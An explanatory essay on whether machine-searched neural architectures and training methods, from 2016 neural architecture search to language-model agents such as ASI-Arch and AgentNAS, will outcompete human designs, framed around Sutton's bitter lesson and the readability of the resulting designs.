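# Will AI-designed architectures and training methods outcompete the ones people understand?

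## The question and the bitter lesson

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights, changing them in small steps until the network performs well on many examples. But people have designed almost everything else, including the layout of the network and the training procedure itself. Since about 2016, researchers have been handing more of that design work to computers too. A program generates many candidate layouts or training rules, tests each one, and keeps those that score best.

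It is uncertain whether the designs produced by such searches will replace the ones people write, and whether anyone will be able to read and explain the winning designs. Much of the argument goes back to a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

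### How a network learns

A neural network's architecture is the set of operations it applies, their order and the connections between them. Most language models use the transformer, an architecture that a team at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer reads text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, an operation called attention computes how relevant every earlier token is and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their relevance. Simpler layers then process each position separately, and the pattern repeats many times.

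Language models get most of their ability from pretraining, a long first stage in which the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, and the pretraining loss is the average over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. People who design architectures and optimizers for language models mostly compete on how far they can lower this loss with a given amount of computation.

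To bring the loss down, training needs to know which way to move each weight. The gradient supplies this. It is a list with one number per weight, and each number gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. The simplest one, gradient descent, moves every weight a little way against its gradient:

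new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Suppose there is a single weight, *w*, and the loss is *w*². At *w* = 3 the loss is 9 and the gradient is 6. With a step size of 0.1 the weight moves to 2.4 and the loss drops to 5.76. Real training does this for billions of weights at once, hundreds of thousands of times. AdamW, the hand-designed optimizer that has long been the standard baseline for language models, builds on this step and fits in a few lines of code. It keeps a running average of each weight's past gradients and another of their squares, and uses both to scale each weight's movement separately. It also shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

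Training a model already involves two algorithms. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) illustrates them with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that is as capable as a person in all areas.) The inner algorithm looks at the pixels and chooses moves. The outer algorithm, which people wrote and which usually involves gradient descent, edits the inner one so that it plays better. A third level could be added, a search that edits the outer algorithm. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and the dispute is over how much of the design work it will take over from people.

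### Sutton's argument

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective "by a large margin". The reason is that the price of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. Over a project of ordinary length, however, researchers tend to treat the available computation as fixed, so they try to improve results by building in what they know about the problem. This works for a while, but the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge has often complicated the program in ways that make it hard to use the much larger computers that have arrived in the meantime. Other researchers then overtake them with search (trying out possibilities) or learning, the two techniques that Sutton thinks can make use of almost any amount of computation. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers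 are fond of the built-in knowledge that these techniques outperform.

His first case is chess. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on methods that used human understanding of the game, and some of them objected that people didn't play by brute force. In the 1970s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which estimate from statistics what sequence of sounds or words lies behind a recording. The statistical systems won, and deep learning later moved speech recognition further away from built-in knowledge. Computer vision moved from programs that searched for edges, or for SIFT features (descriptions of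 distinctive image patches, computed by a hand-designed method), to networks that learn their own features from examples.

Sutton, a very experienced researcher, chose these success stories in hindsight. He doesn't count the cases where hand-built knowledge held up, so the essay shows a recurring pattern but not how often it fails. The winning networks in the vision example also still use human knowledge, though it is far more general than the knowledge built into SIFT. Sutton notes that they keep convolution and certain invariances. Convolution applies the same small filter at every position in an image, and people built it in because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears.

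### The narrow reading

The bitter lesson can be read as advice to stop writing facts about the world into programs but to keep writing learning algorithms. Byrnes defended this reading in a comment under his post, after a reader complained that the post failed to grapple with the lesson. He argued that the mistake Sutton describes is hard-coding facts like "tyres are black" or "the queen is a valuable chess piece", and that inventing a better learning algorithm is different. Every success in Sutton's essay is an algorithm that a person wrote, and so is the transformer, which most people in the field would call a prime example of progress.

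That is correct about the essay, but it is weaker as a forecast, because for most of those seventy years hardly anyone had enough computing power to search over learning algorithms. A speech researcher in 1970 could have said, just as correctly, that every working recognizer contained human knowledge of speech. If the lesson holds, hand-made designs should look unbeatable until computation becomes cheap enough for search to beat them.

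Byrnes has a better argument in the post itself. Automated design suits algorithms that run quickly, so that a search can try them millions of times, and that are too complicated for people ever to write by hand. An image classifier meets both conditions, because it runs thousands of times a second and has to capture a great deal of detail about the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm meets neither, because people run one for weeks on a supercomputer and it works by a few general principles, such as gradient descent or the expectation that what has appeared once will probably appear again. So people should design the learning algorithm and use it to produce the classifier.

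The comment thread also includes a way to measure how much a search contributes. Byrnes applied it to a search for new reinforcement-learning rules that John Co-Reyes and colleagues published in 2021. Byrnes estimated that running the best result would take probably many thousands of lines of ordinary code, all drawn from human knowledge of the subject, plus the one formula that the search had found. That formula, he estimated, held at most 104 bits of information, the size of thirteen characters of plain text. One of the searches did settle on temporal-difference learning, a classic method that Sutton developed in the 1980s, but the researchers had deliberately made their search space (the set of designs a search can express and try) wide enough to include known algorithms.

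The part of the argument about compute is still strong. Nobody can run millions of full-size pretraining runs to compare optimizers, so a search has to judge candidates on proxy tasks, which are smaller experiments, and the design that does best on those may do worse than others at full size. The strength of the part about information depends on the kind of search. A search that gets a single score from each trial gains little information per trial, but a method that computes gradients for the learning rule itself can adjust thousands of numbers at a time. A language model that proposes new training code has also been trained on the published literature, so it starts with knowledge that older searches lacked. The claim that good learning algorithms are simple is harder to assess. The known ones are simple, but that may be because people could hardly have found complicated ones.

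### The wide reading

On the wide reading, the learning algorithm is one more hand-made part that will be replaced by a learned one, as SIFT was. The idea is much older than Sutton's essay. Jürgen Schmidhuber has spent his career asking whether machines can learn better learning algorithms than the most widely used ones, which "were invented and hardwired by humans" (*Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, 2026). His 1987 diploma thesis started from genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by varying them and keeping those that score well. The thesis applied this method to itself, so that evolution would also improve the evolutionary procedure, with further levels above that. Neural networks that could inspect and run their own weight-changing rules followed in 1992. Reinforcement learners that could modify the way they modified themselves followed in 1994, with a check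 that kept only the changes that raised their rate of reward.

Schmidhuber sets a demanding standard for this. The learning algorithm must be written in a general programming language, and the system must be able to rewrite any part of it. Adjusting a few settings of a human-designed algorithm does not qualify. Byrnes, from the opposite camp, uses nearly the same standard and thinks most meta-learning research in 2021 did not meet it. The early work had to be small because computation was so expensive. Schmidhuber estimates that it cost about a hundred million times more in 1987 than it does today. Results from those decades are therefore weak evidence for or against the idea.

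Two months after Sutton's essay, Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) turned the wide reading into a research programme. Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, contrasts two routes to general AI. On the manual path, researchers invent the building blocks one by one, and a very large team eventually has to combine them. Clune's "very partial" list of blocks has more than fifty entries, including convolution, attention and optimizers such as Adam, the predecessor of AdamW. The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which would learn the blocks instead. It needs to learn architectures, learn the learning algorithms, and generate the environments in which the learning happens.

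Clune's main evidence is historical and overlaps with Sutton's. In field after field, people first program the whole system by hand, then use learning to combine hand-made components, and finally have the system learn everything. Computer vision reached the last stage around 2012. Clune expects the same sequence in the design of machine learning systems, and when he wrote, architecture searches had already beaten human designs on standard image benchmarks. He cites Sutton's essay for its claim that simple algorithms able to use massive computation tend to win in the long run. He also cites Darwinian evolution as an existence proof, since it is an unintelligent process that produced the human mind.

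The argument is weakest where it moves from image features to learning rules. A network that learns features gets feedback from every image, while a learning rule can be judged only after it has trained something. Clune concedes that meta-learning therefore takes a lot of computation, and that this limits how long and complex the practice tasks can be. He also says that evolution required "unfathomable amounts of computation", so it proves that the approach can work but gives little indication of how much computation we would need. Byrnes answers the biological analogy by pointing out that the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but did not breed aircraft over many generations.

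One kind of learned learning is nonetheless in everyday use. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, an ability that pretraining produced without anyone programming it. Byrnes acknowledges this kind of learning, which OpenAI's GPT-3 already showed, but doubts that it would be enough for general intelligence on its own. It also hasn't replaced human-designed training methods, because a hand-written optimizer still trained the network that learns this way.

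Clune thought hand-built systems would probably stay ahead in the near and middle term, and that learned ones would then overtake them quickly. He thought the automated route was more likely to reach general AI first, though with "high uncertainty". He also thought a successful AI-GA would likely produce a complex machine "whose inner workings we do not understand", and that people would then want to build general AI by hand as well, to learn how it works. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune explains his decision to co-found Recursive Superintelligence, which pursues the programme commercially. The Decoder reported that the company raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Investors evidently find the wide reading plausible, though they are also betting on the team.

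### What Sutton's own words support

Near the end of the essay, Sutton writes that AI systems need good approximations to the world, "but the search for them should be by our methods, not by us". Supporters of either reading can cite this line. The search is for approximations to the complexity of the outside world, such as space, objects, other agents and symmetries, and the methods that do the searching are ours. Taken literally, the sentence supports the narrow reading, in which people write learning algorithms and then don't interfere with what those algorithms learn.

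The surrounding paragraph offers some support for the other side. Sutton says we should build in "only the meta-methods" that can capture the world's complexity, and warns that building in our discoveries makes it harder to see how discovering works. The optimizer AdamW is also a discovery, so his reasoning seems to cover it, though he never applies it to optimizers and none of his examples are optimizers.

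His later statements lean towards human authorship. "You need fancy algorithms", he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview from 2026, provided that they scale with computation. In a lecture at MIT that May he said that the core of a general AI could be "something like five pages of code", according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Five pages is a length that people can write and read. (A search could write five pages too, of course.)

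Yet Sutton does want the system to learn one part of the optimizer. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes his proposed agent design, OaK, in which every weight has its own step size and the system learns those step sizes as it runs. Sutton says in the Sequoia Capital interview that this is meant to stop a network from overwriting old knowledge when it learns something new. Weights that hold established knowledge would get tiny step sizes and barely move, while others stay free to change. People would still write the rule that learns the step sizes, so Sutton's position is close to the narrow reading, with some settings of a human-written algorithm learned.

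Sutton regards language models as both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they use huge amounts of computation but also depend on text that people wrote. Rogers (2026) calls this a loophole of human knowledge in the bitter lesson. Sutton's objection is to the data and doesn't address who designs the learning algorithm. Neither that objection nor his intentions can settle which reading of the lesson will prove right, and cheaper computation helps a search over training rules just as it once helped a search over chess moves.

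### Three questions inside the forecast

"Will AI-designed methods win?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

An automated search can contribute more or less to a design. One that tunes the number of layers in a human architecture contributes very little, and even an ambitious search works within a search space that somebody defined. A useful test from Byrnes is whether the search did most of the design work or filled in a blank that people had left for it.

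A design is readable if a competent person can follow what it does, step by step. It is understood if people can also say why it works and predict where it will fail. For example, anyone with some training can read the update rule of the Adam optimizer in a minute, but Adam had been in wide use for years when Sashank Reddi and colleagues showed in 2018 that it settles on the wrong answer on a certain very simple problem. A design is opaque if it is not even readable, because its rule lies in learned weights or because it consists of more interacting changes than anyone can keep track of. These words apply to the design, not to the network that comes out of training. A trained language model is largely opaque even when its architecture and optimizer would fit on a page.

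To outcompete human designs, an AI-designed architecture or training method must beat the best well-tuned human design at the scale of real use, after counting all the resources it takes, and people must adopt it instead. These conditions matter because almost any new optimizer looks good beside AdamW with a badly chosen step size, and a gain on a proxy task can vanish in a large run. An optimizer that needs 5 per cent fewer steps but makes each step 10 per cent slower lengthens the training run by about 4.5 per cent, even before counting the compute used in the search that found it. Human designs also keep improving. In 2024 people came up with Muon, an optimizer that treats a layer's weights as a matrix and orthogonalizes its updates (roughly, evens out their strength in different directions).

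Byrnes expects a learning algorithm that is a tangled black box to run many orders of magnitude slower than one that people designed, because neither programmers nor compilers can identify what to speed up. A commenter on the post thought the slowdown would be far smaller, because people can choose an architecture that suits the fastest available hardware and let learning make use of the operations it offers. A large enough slowdown would keep opaque designs out of practical use, however well they learned.

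In practice, whether people designed a method, whether they can understand it, and whether it wins do not always go together. People designed both the transformer and SIFT, and both are readable, but the transformer won while SIFT lost to learned features. Lion, an optimizer that a search found as a short program, is readable but has not displaced AdamW as the usual baseline. VeLO, an optimizer that is itself a small neural network, is opaque and has not taken over large-scale training either. DiscoRL, a learned rule for reinforcement learning, is also opaque, but it has beaten hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games, a real win though at a smaller scale than practical use.

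An algorithm written by people isn't necessarily easy to understand. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, learned through what Byrnes calls a rather complicated algorithm, with half a dozen named components that people wrote. Clune expects that designing AI by hand will eventually produce systems with dozens or hundreds of such components, many of them black boxes, and that engineers will no longer be able to tell which one to adjust when something goes wrong.

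## Architectures found by search, from 2016 to 2026

Researchers had bred small neural networks with genetic algorithms for decades before Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google started the modern field of neural architecture search in 2016. They trained one network to design others, and its designs were about as accurate as the ones people had made. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) credit them with the first such result of the deep learning era, "although at a very large computational cost".

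### The controller and the random baseline

Zoph and Le called the designing network a controller. It wrote out each design as a string of choices. For every layer it picked the height and width of the filters from a menu of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, picked the number of filters from another short menu, and chose which earlier layers to take input from. A program then built the network, trained it on CIFAR-10 (a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes) and measured its accuracy on images held back from training. That accuracy was the controller's reward. After each trial the controller's own weights moved in the direction

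(R − b) × gradient of log P

where R is the reward, b is a running average of recent rewards, and P is the probability the controller had given to that design. If the running average was 91 per cent and a design scored 93, every choice in it became more likely. If it scored 89, every choice became less likely, including the good ones. A single score can't show which of several dozen choices deserved the credit, so the method needs a great many trials.

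Google's search trained 12,800 networks, using as many as 800 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) at once. The best network misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test images, about the same as the best hand-designed networks of the time.

Later searches did better. In 2017 Zoph, Le and two colleagues had the controller design only a small block, called a cell, on CIFAR-10, then stacked copies of the winning cell into a much larger network for ImageNet, the standard benchmark with a thousand classes of object. The resulting network, NASNet, reached 82.7 per cent accuracy, 1.2 points above the best human design, with 28 per cent less computation. A year later Esteban Real and colleagues replaced the controller with an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of designs and mutates the better ones. Their AmoebaNet reached 83.9 per cent. For a while, searched networks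 led the benchmark the field cared about most, but they lost the lead after 2020, when researchers adapted the transformer to images by hand and trained it on far more data.

By then the claims for the search itself were already in doubt. Newer methods had cut the computation needed about a thousandfold by sharing weights. They train one large network that contains all the candidates, and score each candidate using the weights it inherits. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar of Carnegie Mellon University compared a leading method of this kind, ENAS, with random search, which samples designs at random from the same search space and keeps the best. Random search did at least as well on both the image benchmark CIFAR-10 and a small language benchmark. With weight sharing, random search set a new record for architecture search on the language benchmark and came close to the record on CIFAR-10.

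This was damaging because if designs drawn at random from a search space perform about as well as those a clever algorithm picks, the algorithm contributes very little. Most of the quality then comes from the people who defined the space and filled it with parts they knew to be good. NASNet's cells, for instance, could combine only convolutions, pooling and a few other operations already common in hand-made networks. Jeong and colleagues cite several later studies in which the range of designs a space could express mattered at least as much as the search algorithm. This didn't make NASNet a bad network, but without a random baseline, readers had little way to judge how much of a design came from the machine, and many early papers didn't include one.

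### What language models kept

Eight researchers at Google designed the transformer without architecture search, though the company's enthusiasm for the method was then at its height. In 2019 David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le started an evolutionary search from the transformer, tested the variants on English–German translation, and called the winner the Evolved Transformer. It added wide convolutions, gates and parallel branches. At one size it matched the translation quality of the original large transformer with 37.6 per cent fewer parameters (weights).

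Hardly anyone uses the Evolved Transformer now. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google retested dozens of proposed changes to the transformer under the same set-up. Most of them, including the Evolved Transformer, brought no meaningful gain. One difficulty is that a more elaborate design has to keep its advantage on new tasks, at new sizes and on hardware that engineers have tuned for the plain transformer.

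David So, Quoc Le and other colleagues tried again in 2021 with a wider search space. The search still began from the transformer, but it edited small programs made of basic operations such as adding, multiplying and taking a maximum. With the resulting architecture, Primer, training a 500-million-parameter language model to a given loss took a quarter of the compute it took with the original version of T5, one of Google's transformers. The saving was smaller against a more up-to-date transformer. At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer matched a transformer similar to one of the smaller GPT-3 models with about a third of the training compute.

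The search had found a list of changes, and So and colleagues traced most of the benefit to two of them. One adds a short convolution after attention computes its queries, keys and values (the three lists of numbers it uses to compare tokens and pass information between them). The other is squared ReLU. ReLU, a function that many networks apply between layers, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Squared ReLU then squares the result, so −2 becomes 0 and 3 becomes 9.

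People kept squared ReLU. NVIDIA used it in its Nemotron-4 language models, and Andrej Karpathy used it in nanochat, a small open-source language model project. Most large transformers leave out the short convolutions, but they are common in the linear-attention models that later searches started from, where other researchers had their own reasons for using them. Primer as a whole did not replace the transformer. Squared ReLU survived from a large search as a one-line change that anyone can read and that people could test separately from the search's other changes. Researchers can also partly explain why it works. Some human-designed layers multiply two different projections of the same input, and squared ReLU does something similar with only one projection, so it gets some of the same effect without additional weights.

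### ASI-Arch

Those searches chose from menus of operations or made random edits. Around 2023, researchers began using large language models to write candidate designs as code, so designs no longer had to come from a menu. The most publicized example is ASI-Arch, which a team mostly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University released in July 2025. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan et al., 2025) compares ASI-Arch's designs to Move 37, a move by DeepMind's AlphaGo that surprised professional Go players in 2016.

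ASI-Arch worked on linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention instead keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it at each token, so doubling the text only doubles the work, though a fixed memory has to lose something. The starting design was DeltaNet, a human one. Its memory is a table of numbers S, and at each token it applies the rule

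new S = old S + β (v − old S · k) kᵀ

The key k works as an address, v is the value that belongs at that address, and β sets how strongly to overwrite. The bracketed term is the difference between what the memory should return for this key and what it returns now. With β at 1 and a key of length 1, the updated memory returns exactly v for that key. Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, also lets old contents fade.

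Language models play three roles in the search. The Researcher proposes a design and writes the code, starting from one of the ten best designs so far and looking at four others from the next forty. Its proposal must pass a check that the idea is new and that the code doesn't let the network see the tokens it is supposed to predict. The Engineer trains the network and, if the code crashes, must use the error log to fix it, so that a good idea isn't lost to a small coding mistake. The Analyst compares the result with closely related designs, writes up what seems to have helped, and looks for relevant lessons in a library that a language model extracted from nearly a hundred human-written papers on linear attention. The Researcher gets the Analyst's notes for the next round.

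Each design's score is the plain average of three numbers: its improvement over DeltaNet in loss, its improvement on benchmarks, and a mark from another language model for the design's quality and novelty. Liu and colleagues added the third number to discourage designs that raise the scores without being better, but it also creates a new way to cheat, because a design can gain by looking impressive to a language model. The search's aims were also modest. It discarded any design whose loss was more than 10 per cent below the baseline, on the assumption that the design had access to the answers. That assumption is usually right, but the rule would also have discarded a real breakthrough.

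The system first trained 1,773 designs at 20 million parameters on a billion tokens each, using about 10,000 GPU-hours. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks. After removing designs that were too complicated or too large, the team trained about 400 at 340 million parameters, using another 10,000 GPU-hours, and declared 106 of them state of the art (105 in a later revision of the paper). Finally, the team trained five of the best on 15 billion tokens alongside three human designs: DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2, another model whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

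| Design | Made by | Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | Average benchmark accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | people | 27.41 | 46.54 |
| Gated DeltaNet | people | 27.62 | 47.32 |
| Mamba2 | people | 27.08 | 47.84 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | ASI-Arch | 26.62 | 48.18 |
| HierGateNet | ASI-Arch | 26.56 | 48.24 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | ASI-Arch | 26.37 | 48.29 |
| ContentSharpRouter | ASI-Arch | 26.80 | 48.34 |
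| PathGateFusionNet | ASI-Arch | 26.76 | 48.51 |

Perplexity expresses the loss as, roughly, the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between. All five searched designs do slightly better on both measures. The best beats Mamba2 by 0.67 points of accuracy, but the table has only one figure per model and doesn't show how much it would vary if the team trained the same design again.

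### Are the gains real?

Some early readers suspected that the whole result was luck, because among enough similar networks a few will score well by chance. The first stage, which used only 500 questions from each benchmark, is open to this objection. At scores near 37 per cent, the standard error is about two points on one benchmark and about 0.8 on the average of seven. Many of the listed designs led Gated DeltaNet by less than that. Another listed design, SpectralContextMixer, should not have passed the filter, because its first-stage loss was 5.15 against DeltaNet's 4.57 and its benchmark score was also slightly lower. The paper prints the gap in loss with a minus sign, as though it were an improvement.

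Luck is a poor explanation for the loss figures, though, because training loss is much less noisy than a benchmark score. At 340 million parameters, for example, HybridGateFlow's loss was 0.077 lower than Gated DeltaNet's. The five finalists also kept their lead in a training run fifteen times longer.

A more serious worry is that the advantage shrinks as models grow. FusionFeedback-MixNormNet had a loss 0.26 below Gated DeltaNet's at 20 million parameters, but only 0.03 below it at 340 million. Some shrinkage is normal, because losses get smaller in larger models and because picking winners on a noisy first test exaggerates their early scores. But commercial language models have hundreds of times more parameters than the finalists and train on a thousand times more text. The revised paper adds tests at 1.3 billion parameters and tries the designs in other model families, which helps, but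 the tests are still far below commercial scale.

ASI-Arch stopped runs that took two or three times as long as their peers, so a design could be noticeably slower than DeltaNet and still pass. Speed is a main reason to use linear attention, so a model that is 30 per cent slower is much less useful.

Liu and colleagues also claim the first scaling law for scientific discovery, because the number of winning designs rose linearly with the computation spent. Any search with a steady success rate, including a random one, will give a straight line. Counting the designs that clear a fixed bar can't show whether more computation gives better designs, which is what would matter. They also didn't include a random-search baseline of the kind Li and Talwalkar had asked for. Since three quarters of the first-stage designs beat DeltaNet, it would be useful to know how well a simple program that shuffled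 the same parts would have done.

Anyone who knows the field can tell what the designs do from their code. The five finalists all split the signal into several paths, such as a short convolution, a long convolution, the delta rule and a plain copy, and use learned gates to set how much of each path to let through at each token. FusionGatedFIRNet, for example, gives every path its own gate instead of dividing a fixed total among the paths, as gates usually do, so the network can use nearby and distant words at full strength together. Saying why this works is harder, because the Analyst estimated each part's contribution by comparing related designs that usually differ in more than one way. Removing one part at a time from the finished network would have given a clearer answer.

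So far, companies have adopted the human-designed baselines. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which came out two months after ASI-Arch, uses Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear uses a refinement of Gated DeltaNet by Moonshot's own researchers. Both companies had probably made their plans before the ASI-Arch paper appeared, so their choices aren't a judgment on the paper. Still, a design found by search that clearly beat Gated DeltaNet at full size would have been worth a great deal of money to them.

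A narrower search provides better evidence about scale. *Composer* (Acun, 2026) describes a system that looks for good ways to combine known kinds of layer into hybrid language models, tests them at small scale, and enlarges the best ones by fixed rules. At every size from 350 million to 8 billion parameters, the resulting models had lower validation loss than the Llama 3.2 architecture, which people at Meta designed. Their average accuracy was up to about two points higher, and they were more efficient to train and use. This is a real advantage at a useful size, although people supplied all the parts and the system only arranged them. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, 2026) describes giving language-model agents more freedom and reports designs that match or surpass hand-made baselines. Its abstract calls this a clear step toward recursive self-improvement.

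### Dividing the work

When a language model writes the designs, it is hard to tell whether a good result comes from the search or from what the model learned in training. AgentNAS, which Jeong and colleagues published in July 2026, separates the two. First, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposes up to eight complete networks at a time, receives their scores after a shortened training run, and proposes more, up to a total of 160. The language model then divides the best network, called the seed, into at most twenty slots and writes up to eight interchangeable modules for each. This allows up to 8²⁰ combinations, about a billion billion. An early version with a slot for every operation allowed around 10⁹⁰. Finally, an ordinary evolutionary search of the 2018 kind, with no language model involved, tries at most 160 combinations.

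Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS on 17 deliberately varied tasks, including heart recordings, sound clips, fluid flow and the outcomes of chess games. For seven of them, the researchers gave the language model the shapes of the inputs and outputs under a placeholder name, without telling it what the data were about. It identified the subject only for the chess task. AgentNAS beat the best published result on 11 of the 17 tasks, counting results from networks that experts had designed for the particular task. On a task with images projected onto a sphere, the best published error was 48.2 per cent. The seed had an error of 45.1 per cent, and the evolutionary search reduced it to 38.7.

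The seeds alone had beaten the published results on ten tasks. The evolutionary search added only one more, the heart recordings, although it reduced the error on most tasks and increased it slightly on two. So most of the wins over human designs came from the language model's first stage, which draws on a huge body of human work. According to Jeong and colleagues, the model's proposals improve fast and then level off, and the later search is useful mainly after that point. It is therefore hard to divide the credit between people and machines, because a language model that writes a menu of slots from its knowledge of the literature is replacing some of the handwork while still relying on what people have already discovered.

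The main results come from one run per task, and the scores they are compared with come from older papers whose methods had different budgets. Every network also had to train on a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory. The results are therefore weak evidence about large language models. This kind of search could soon matter to the many laboratories that need a decent network for an unusual kind of data and have nobody to design one.

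*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, September 2026) gives the language model even less to start with, providing neither a seed design nor a search space. The system keeps every design it has tried in a family tree, and its main idea is to choose which branch to develop next by averaging only the top scores in each branch. If it used the single best score instead, one lucky result could use up the whole budget, while a plain average would lower a branch's value because of bold experiments that failed. Suppose a design and its descendants scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The best score is 0.9 and the plain average is 0.55, but the average of the top half is 0.85, which the two failures don't affect. If later descendants score poorly, the branch's value slowly falls and the search goes back to another branch.

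At each step, the system starts at the tree's empty root and repeatedly moves to the most valuable child until it reaches a design that can still have more children. One agent reads the history along that path and suggests a refinement, an experiment or the removal of something that isn't helping, and another writes the code. The reward includes a bonus for small networks. The bonus and the removals help counter the tendency of designs found by search to accumulate parts.

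The resulting network had a test error of 2.05 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 15.09 per cent on CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes. Both results were better than those of the searches Yu and colleagues compared it with. It also beat the strongest listed rival on all six medical imaging tasks in a set. In a controlled test on CIFAR-10, the tree did better than asking the language model for designs directly, following the single best design, or following the plain average. This test is more informative than the benchmark results because it isolates what the search adds. The benchmark results are also less impressive than they sound, because AmoebaNet had reached about 2.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 in 2018, and a hand-designed vision transformer reached 0.5 per cent in 2020 by first training on a much larger collection of images.

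The search also has "no seed" only in the sense that its tree starts empty. The language model was trained on text about nearly every successful image network of the past fifteen years, so its task is very different from that of a system with no prior exposure to convolutions.

Loo and Braga-Neto (2026) give evidence for the other side of the argument in *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery*. They simulated a community of 16 small laboratories designing networks for physics problems over 20 rounds. In each laboratory, one language-model agent proposed networks built from five known kinds of block, and another reviewed the work of its peers. They then repeated the simulation with simple fixed rules in place of the language models, on the same training budget. Over three runs on each of five problems, the accuracy of the two versions was statistically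 indistinguishable, but the language models made the process two to four times slower.

The language-model version always ended with mixtures of several kinds of block, while the simple rules often settled on the textbook design for each problem. On simulated fluid flow, the mixtures averaged 2.2 million parameters, against 5.6 million for the rule-based designs. On three of the five problems, however, the mixtures were larger, though Loo and Braga-Neto describe them as lean. The planner chose to mix blocks in 99.8 per cent of its decisions, partly because its prompt included an instruction to preserve variety, so the mixtures may reflect the prompt more than the physics.

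This result is similar to Li and Talwalkar's finding, but narrower. The language model was Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, far weaker than the models behind AgentNAS, and the menu of five blocks left little room for its knowledge to help. When people write a short menu of options, a simple search that uses little compute seems to do about as well as a more sophisticated one. EvoTreeNAD and AgentNAS suggest that a language model is worth using when it can write the components itself.

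### Changing the network while it trains

All the methods above produce an architecture and then train it. In November 2026, Amnon Shashua's startup doubleAI reported on an agent that alters a network during training. The agent reads the network's internal state, tries to work out what the network is failing to learn, and then changes the data, the training objective, the update rule or the architecture. Often it writes a short program and inserts it as a new layer, which the company calls a code layer. Gradient descent continues to train everything else, including how much the network relies on the new layer.

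The argument for this is that gradient descent picks up statistical patterns very well but often learns shortcuts that hold only on the training data, while a program applies the same rule to every input, including new ones. Gradient descent can't build a program in small steps, so the agent writes one from a handful of failing examples.

DoubleAI's language-model experiment used nanochat, the Karpathy project that uses squared ReLU. Nanochat covers every step from raw text to a working chatbot in roughly 8,000 lines of Python, and trains a model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 for $48, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026); GPT-2 cost some $43,000 to train in 2019. This makes it a good place to try out ideas, though it is far from a frontier model. According to the company's own account, *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), the agent invented a measuring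 tool, which the company named the phantom gradient. It estimates where the network needs something that no existing part provides, and the agent uses it to rank candidate programs before inserting the best one. One of the resulting layers computes gradients of the network's internal representations while the network processes text, and uses them to correct its own recent errors. Ordinarily a network computes gradients only during training, in a separate pass. The company calls layers like this "alien" and describes the results as early.

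Code layers raised accuracy in two other experiments. On CLRS-Text, a collection of problems that require a model to carry out classical algorithms, an ordinary transformer did well on problem sizes it had trained on but failed on the sizes in between, even with twice the training. Code layers raised accuracy at the in-between sizes from 33 to 79 per cent. In the other experiment, doubleAI let the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash act as the agent on itself, with a code layer that reads the model's internal states. Accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems rose from 64 to 71 per cent. Such sets usually hold only a few dozen problems, so the gain may be only a few more correct answers.

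CLRS-Text is also an easy case for the method. Its algorithms have been in textbooks for decades and any capable language model can reproduce them, so an agent allowed to insert exact programs has an obvious way to raise its score. Sutton's bitter lesson warns against building in knowledge like this, but here a machine adds the knowledge quickly and with little effort, and can remove it when it hinders progress. It is an open question whether that is enough to avoid the plateaus Sutton described, which came partly from how slowly people did the work.

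A person could read each code layer in such a network, since it is a short, if odd, program. To understand why the layer is there, they would also need to know what the network was failing to learn when the agent added it, and how earlier changes to the data, the objective and the update rule had already shaped the network. With a complete log, they could follow the first few changes. After several dozen, each depending on those before it, they could still read every line but would in practice be unable to understand the design.

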